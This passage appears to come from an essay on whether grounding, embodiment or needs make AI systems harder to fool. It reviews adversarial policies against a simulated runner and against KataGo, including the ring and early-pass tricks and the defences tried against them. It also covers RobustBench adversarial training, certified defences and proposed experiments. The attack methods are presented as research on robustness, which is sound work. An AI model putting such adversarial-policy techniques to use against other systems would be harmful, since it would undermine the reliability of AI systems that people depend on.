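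The new blocker collapsed into a contorted position on the ground and never stood up. The runner only had to get past it, but usually failed. This blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. A blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1%, so strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

To find out how the collapsed blocker won, the team replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with fixed values from the start of a typical game. The runner then won 99% of its games against the collapsed blocker, but a normal blocker's share of wins against it rose from 47% to 78%. The collapsed blocker must therefore have won by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

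The runner had a simulated body, moved through its surroundings and had learned from the results of its actions, but none of this protected it. Gleave and colleagues also found that the humanoid robots were easier to fool than simpler four-legged ones, whose policies receive fewer numbers as input. This fits the mathematical explanations, according to which an attacker who can influence more inputs can do more damage, but the two kinds of robot also differed in other ways.

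### KataGo and the ring of stones

Go seems an even better place to look for robust agents. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

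In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first successful version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The team blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained another opponent. The new opponent let KataGo enclose some of its stones in a ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond in time and lost the whole group.

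The opponent plays badly enough that human amateurs can beat it, but it beat KataGo, a program that beats the best professionals. A human expert who learned its strategy could also beat KataGo and several other strong programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was a change KataGo's developer had already made, adding positions with rings to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the results for which the two teams reported the amount of search.

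| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule about passing | Ring | No search | 100% |
| 2022, with the rule about passing | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, without the rule | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Late 2023, trained on ring positions | Sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Late 2023, trained on ring positions | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
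| May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The defended versions usually held up well against the attacks they had trained on, but lost to new ones. In the attack with sacrificed stones, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking one back. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network can't be the only cause.

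These results are some of the best evidence for the view that such systems lack understanding. The ring attacks all look much alike to a person, and someone who has had the danger explained can defend against one about as easily as another. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo, even after training on many examples, fails to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. A player who understood why surrounded stones die would presumably see that the shape of the group makes no difference.

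Missing connections with the world are a less likely cause. The game consists only of stones and rules, and KataGo receives the complete position, so it doesn't have to interpret a photograph or connect a caption with an animal. It lacks a general concept of when a group is in danger, and a program could lack that even if all its symbols were perfectly grounded.

### Rewards and needs

An enactivist can argue that neither KataGo nor the runner had anything at stake because, as Rafiee and Sutton themselves point out, the designer chooses the reward. An animal that kept losing its food to the same trick would starve unless it changed, but KataGo played every test game with the same frozen weights, so it could lose a thousand games in the same way.

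KataGo repeated the mistake because its weights were frozen, but an engineer could unfreeze them without giving KataGo any needs. KataGo's developer did something similar by adding the losing positions to its training, and new versions of the attack still worked. Rewarding the wrong goal can't explain the losses either, because KataGo was trained to win games and the attack made it lose them.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play was the problem. A program that only plays against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. This gives the enactivist a better argument. Animals have to deal with predators, rivals and parasites that behave differently from them, and the ones that fail don't survive. Needs might make vision more reliable because creatures that have them must cope with many kinds of threat. But the protection would then come from varied experience,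 which an engineer could also try to provide. The nine rounds of attack and defence were an attempt to do this, with limited success.

Testing an artificial agent that maintains itself would be more informative. Rafiee and Sutton describe some steps towards such an agent, including intrinsic motivation, in which an agent rewards itself for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, so nobody has to set it a particular task. They judge that full autonomy in the enactive sense, in which an agent's standards come from its own organisation, "remains unrealized". If they are right, the machine that enactivists have in mind did not yet exist when Rafiee and Sutton wrote in 2026, so nobody could have measured how easy it is to fool.

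### Training against attacks at scale

Defenses that add nothing anyone calls meaning have a much longer track record. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that doesn't need tuning for each network, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, more than eight times the change to the panda image.

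| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The 2024 network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the activity of a network that has already had adversarial training. The MeanSparse network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Other defences have lost much more, including three published in 2019 and 2020 that each kept less than 0.3%. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the best confirmed result was still 73.71%.

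Results for ImageNet use a limit of 4 steps out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse network with a robust accuracy of 62.12%, though AutoAttack may overstate its robustness, as it did for the CIFAR-10 version. The 30 robust ImageNet networks in the study averaged 46.69%. The choice of attack can change these figures by several points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that one network was right 48.4% of the time under a projected gradient attack with 100 iterations, but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

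Protection also makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared robust networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found an average drop of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10. The gap has narrowed on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network is only about one point less accurate than the undefended network in the table.

Showing networks the attacks during training and adding more pictures produced an improvement from 0% to almost 74%, far larger than any that captions, movement or reward have been shown to produce. The number of pictures could still support the view that understanding consists partly of prior knowledge, since a child doesn't need 300 million extra examples of ten kinds of object to learn to tell a frog from a lorry.

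### How far networks are from people

To find out whether more of the same training would be enough, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on collections of 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The 2024 record in the table is theirs. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for synthetic pictures of perfect quality, becomes

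$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but *E* stays the same. The team converted the loss into accuracy and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, however large the network and training set became. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the computation that went into the record network. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful AI chips then available.

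The researchers suspected that some of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the team tried to classify those 2,629 and got about 64% right on average. If we assume that people would correctly classify the other 7,371, human accuracy comes to 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. With the invalid pictures removed, the network's accuracy was 79.49% and estimated human accuracy was 96.46%.

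The remaining gap of about 17 percentage points, which critics might attribute to understanding, comes from a comparison that favours people. The attack had used the network's weights to find its weak points, and nobody had done the same to the three judges. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their figures do not show how people would do if an attack were designed to fool them. The judges also knew what the study was about, and three people are too few for a precise estimate.

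GPT-4, which had learned from text as well as pictures, got 44% of the 2,629 pictures right, well above the 10% expected from guessing but well below the human average. Since the attack had not targeted GPT-4 either, this seems to be weak evidence against the idea that learning from language brings a system close to human robustness. The evidence is weak because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and GPT-4 may have had trouble with some of them before the attack.

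### Proofs, search and borrowed biology

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. A certified defence provides a proof that no perturbation within ε can change the answer for a given picture. The proof is easy for a classifier that computes a single weighted sum. In the earlier example, a panda photograph of 150,528 numbers had a "gibbon" score of −5, every weight was 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker with ε = 0.007 could push the score above zero. With ε = 0.003, the attacker can raise the score by at most about 4.5, which leaves it below zero, so the answer cannot change.

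Engineers can calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in a deep network might take. The ranges soon become too wide to be useful, because the simplest calculation assumes that every number can reach its worst value at the same time. Engineers therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which limits what it can learn. RobustBench includes one such network, published in 2020, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures were neither proven safe nor fooled by the attack. But it classified only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

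A proof of this kind comes close to showing that resisting small perturbations doesn't require meaning. Such perturbations provably don't change the network's answer on nearly a third of the test pictures, and the proof uses only arithmetic. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker or a new angle, which people also cope with.

Another remedy is more computation at the time of use. Go is a good test of this because KataGo can search for longer. Raising its search from 4,096 visits to 10 million, a more than 2,000-fold increase, only cut the attacker's win rate from 95.7% to 72%, though the two versions of KataGo differed slightly. The attack with sacrificed stones weakened more as search increased. Search presumably helps most when it reaches a position that the network correctly evaluates as bad. If the network also misjudges the positions further ahead, searching more of them repeats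 the mistake.

Another approach copies the structure of animal vision without copying an animal's needs or knowledge. In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, in front of ordinary image classifiers. The model had filters that respond to edges at different angles, and its responses varied randomly, as those of real neurons do. The classifiers became harder to fool with small perturbations. This supports the idea that human vision resists attacks partly because of how it filters light, before it uses any knowledge of objects such as pandas. However, the random variation complicates the result because it can also make an attacker's gradients less reliable.

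*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims in its title that robustness can emerge from "oscillatory predictive learning", without training on attacks or cleaning the picture first. Several earlier defences lost almost all their robust accuracy under stronger attacks, so this claim needs independent tests before it deserves much confidence.

### A controlled test of grounding

The comparison so far favours the remedies that don't involve meaning, but it is unfair. Engineers designed adversarial training to resist attacks and improved it for years, whereas they added captions to make models more useful and rewards to make agents win. CLIP, KataGo and a CIFAR-10 classifier also differ in size, training data and task, so we can't conclude that grounding causes any difference in how easily they are fooled.

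A better experiment would change the grounding and keep everything else the same. Held and Hein did something like this with kittens in 1963. One kitten walked around inside a striped drum while a harness moved a second kitten along the same path in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visually guided movement.

Researchers could do the same with two robots that have identical networks. The first chooses where to move and look. The second receives a recording of everything the first sees, and learns from the same labels for the same number of steps. The researchers would then attack each network using its own weights, with the same ε and amount of computation. They would repeat this with many pairs, and ask people to check that the altered pictures still show what they did before. They should also train new attackers at the end, because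 KataGo's defences looked much better against old attacks than against new ones. If the robots that chose their own views were consistently harder to fool, control would matter in addition to what the robots had seen.

Captions are harder to test. If the researchers replaced each English word in the captions with its own nonsense word, a network that starts with no knowledge of English would learn exactly as much as it would from the originals, because both are arbitrary codes to it. Captions can therefore help such a network only through the information they carry about the pictures. A defender of grounding could accept this and say that grounding consists of the pattern of connections between words and pictures. To test whether language adds anything to ordinary labels, the researchers would need to compare captions with labels that carry equally detailed information.

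Needs are the hardest to isolate. A robot might have to find its own charging points and stop working for good if its battery runs out, with each change in its charge serving as its reward. A second robot could receive the same images and rewards while a technician keeps its battery full. If the two networks start with the same weights and apply the same learning rule to the same data, they will end up with the same weights, and the same perturbations will fool them both. The first robot's need can make a difference only if it changes what the robot experiences, how it learns or how it uses its network's outputs.

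An enactivist can accept this and say that needs work by changing those things. A robot that could run out of power would explore differently and learn from mistakes that no engineer had thought to include. Researchers could test this claim by letting such a robot operate on its own, recording its experiences, and measuring how hard it is to fool. They could then train a second robot, with nothing at stake, on the recording. If the second robot became just as hard to fool, the need would have been a good source of training, but the protection would not depend on having one. If it remained easier to fool, the researchers would have to look for what the recording had left out.
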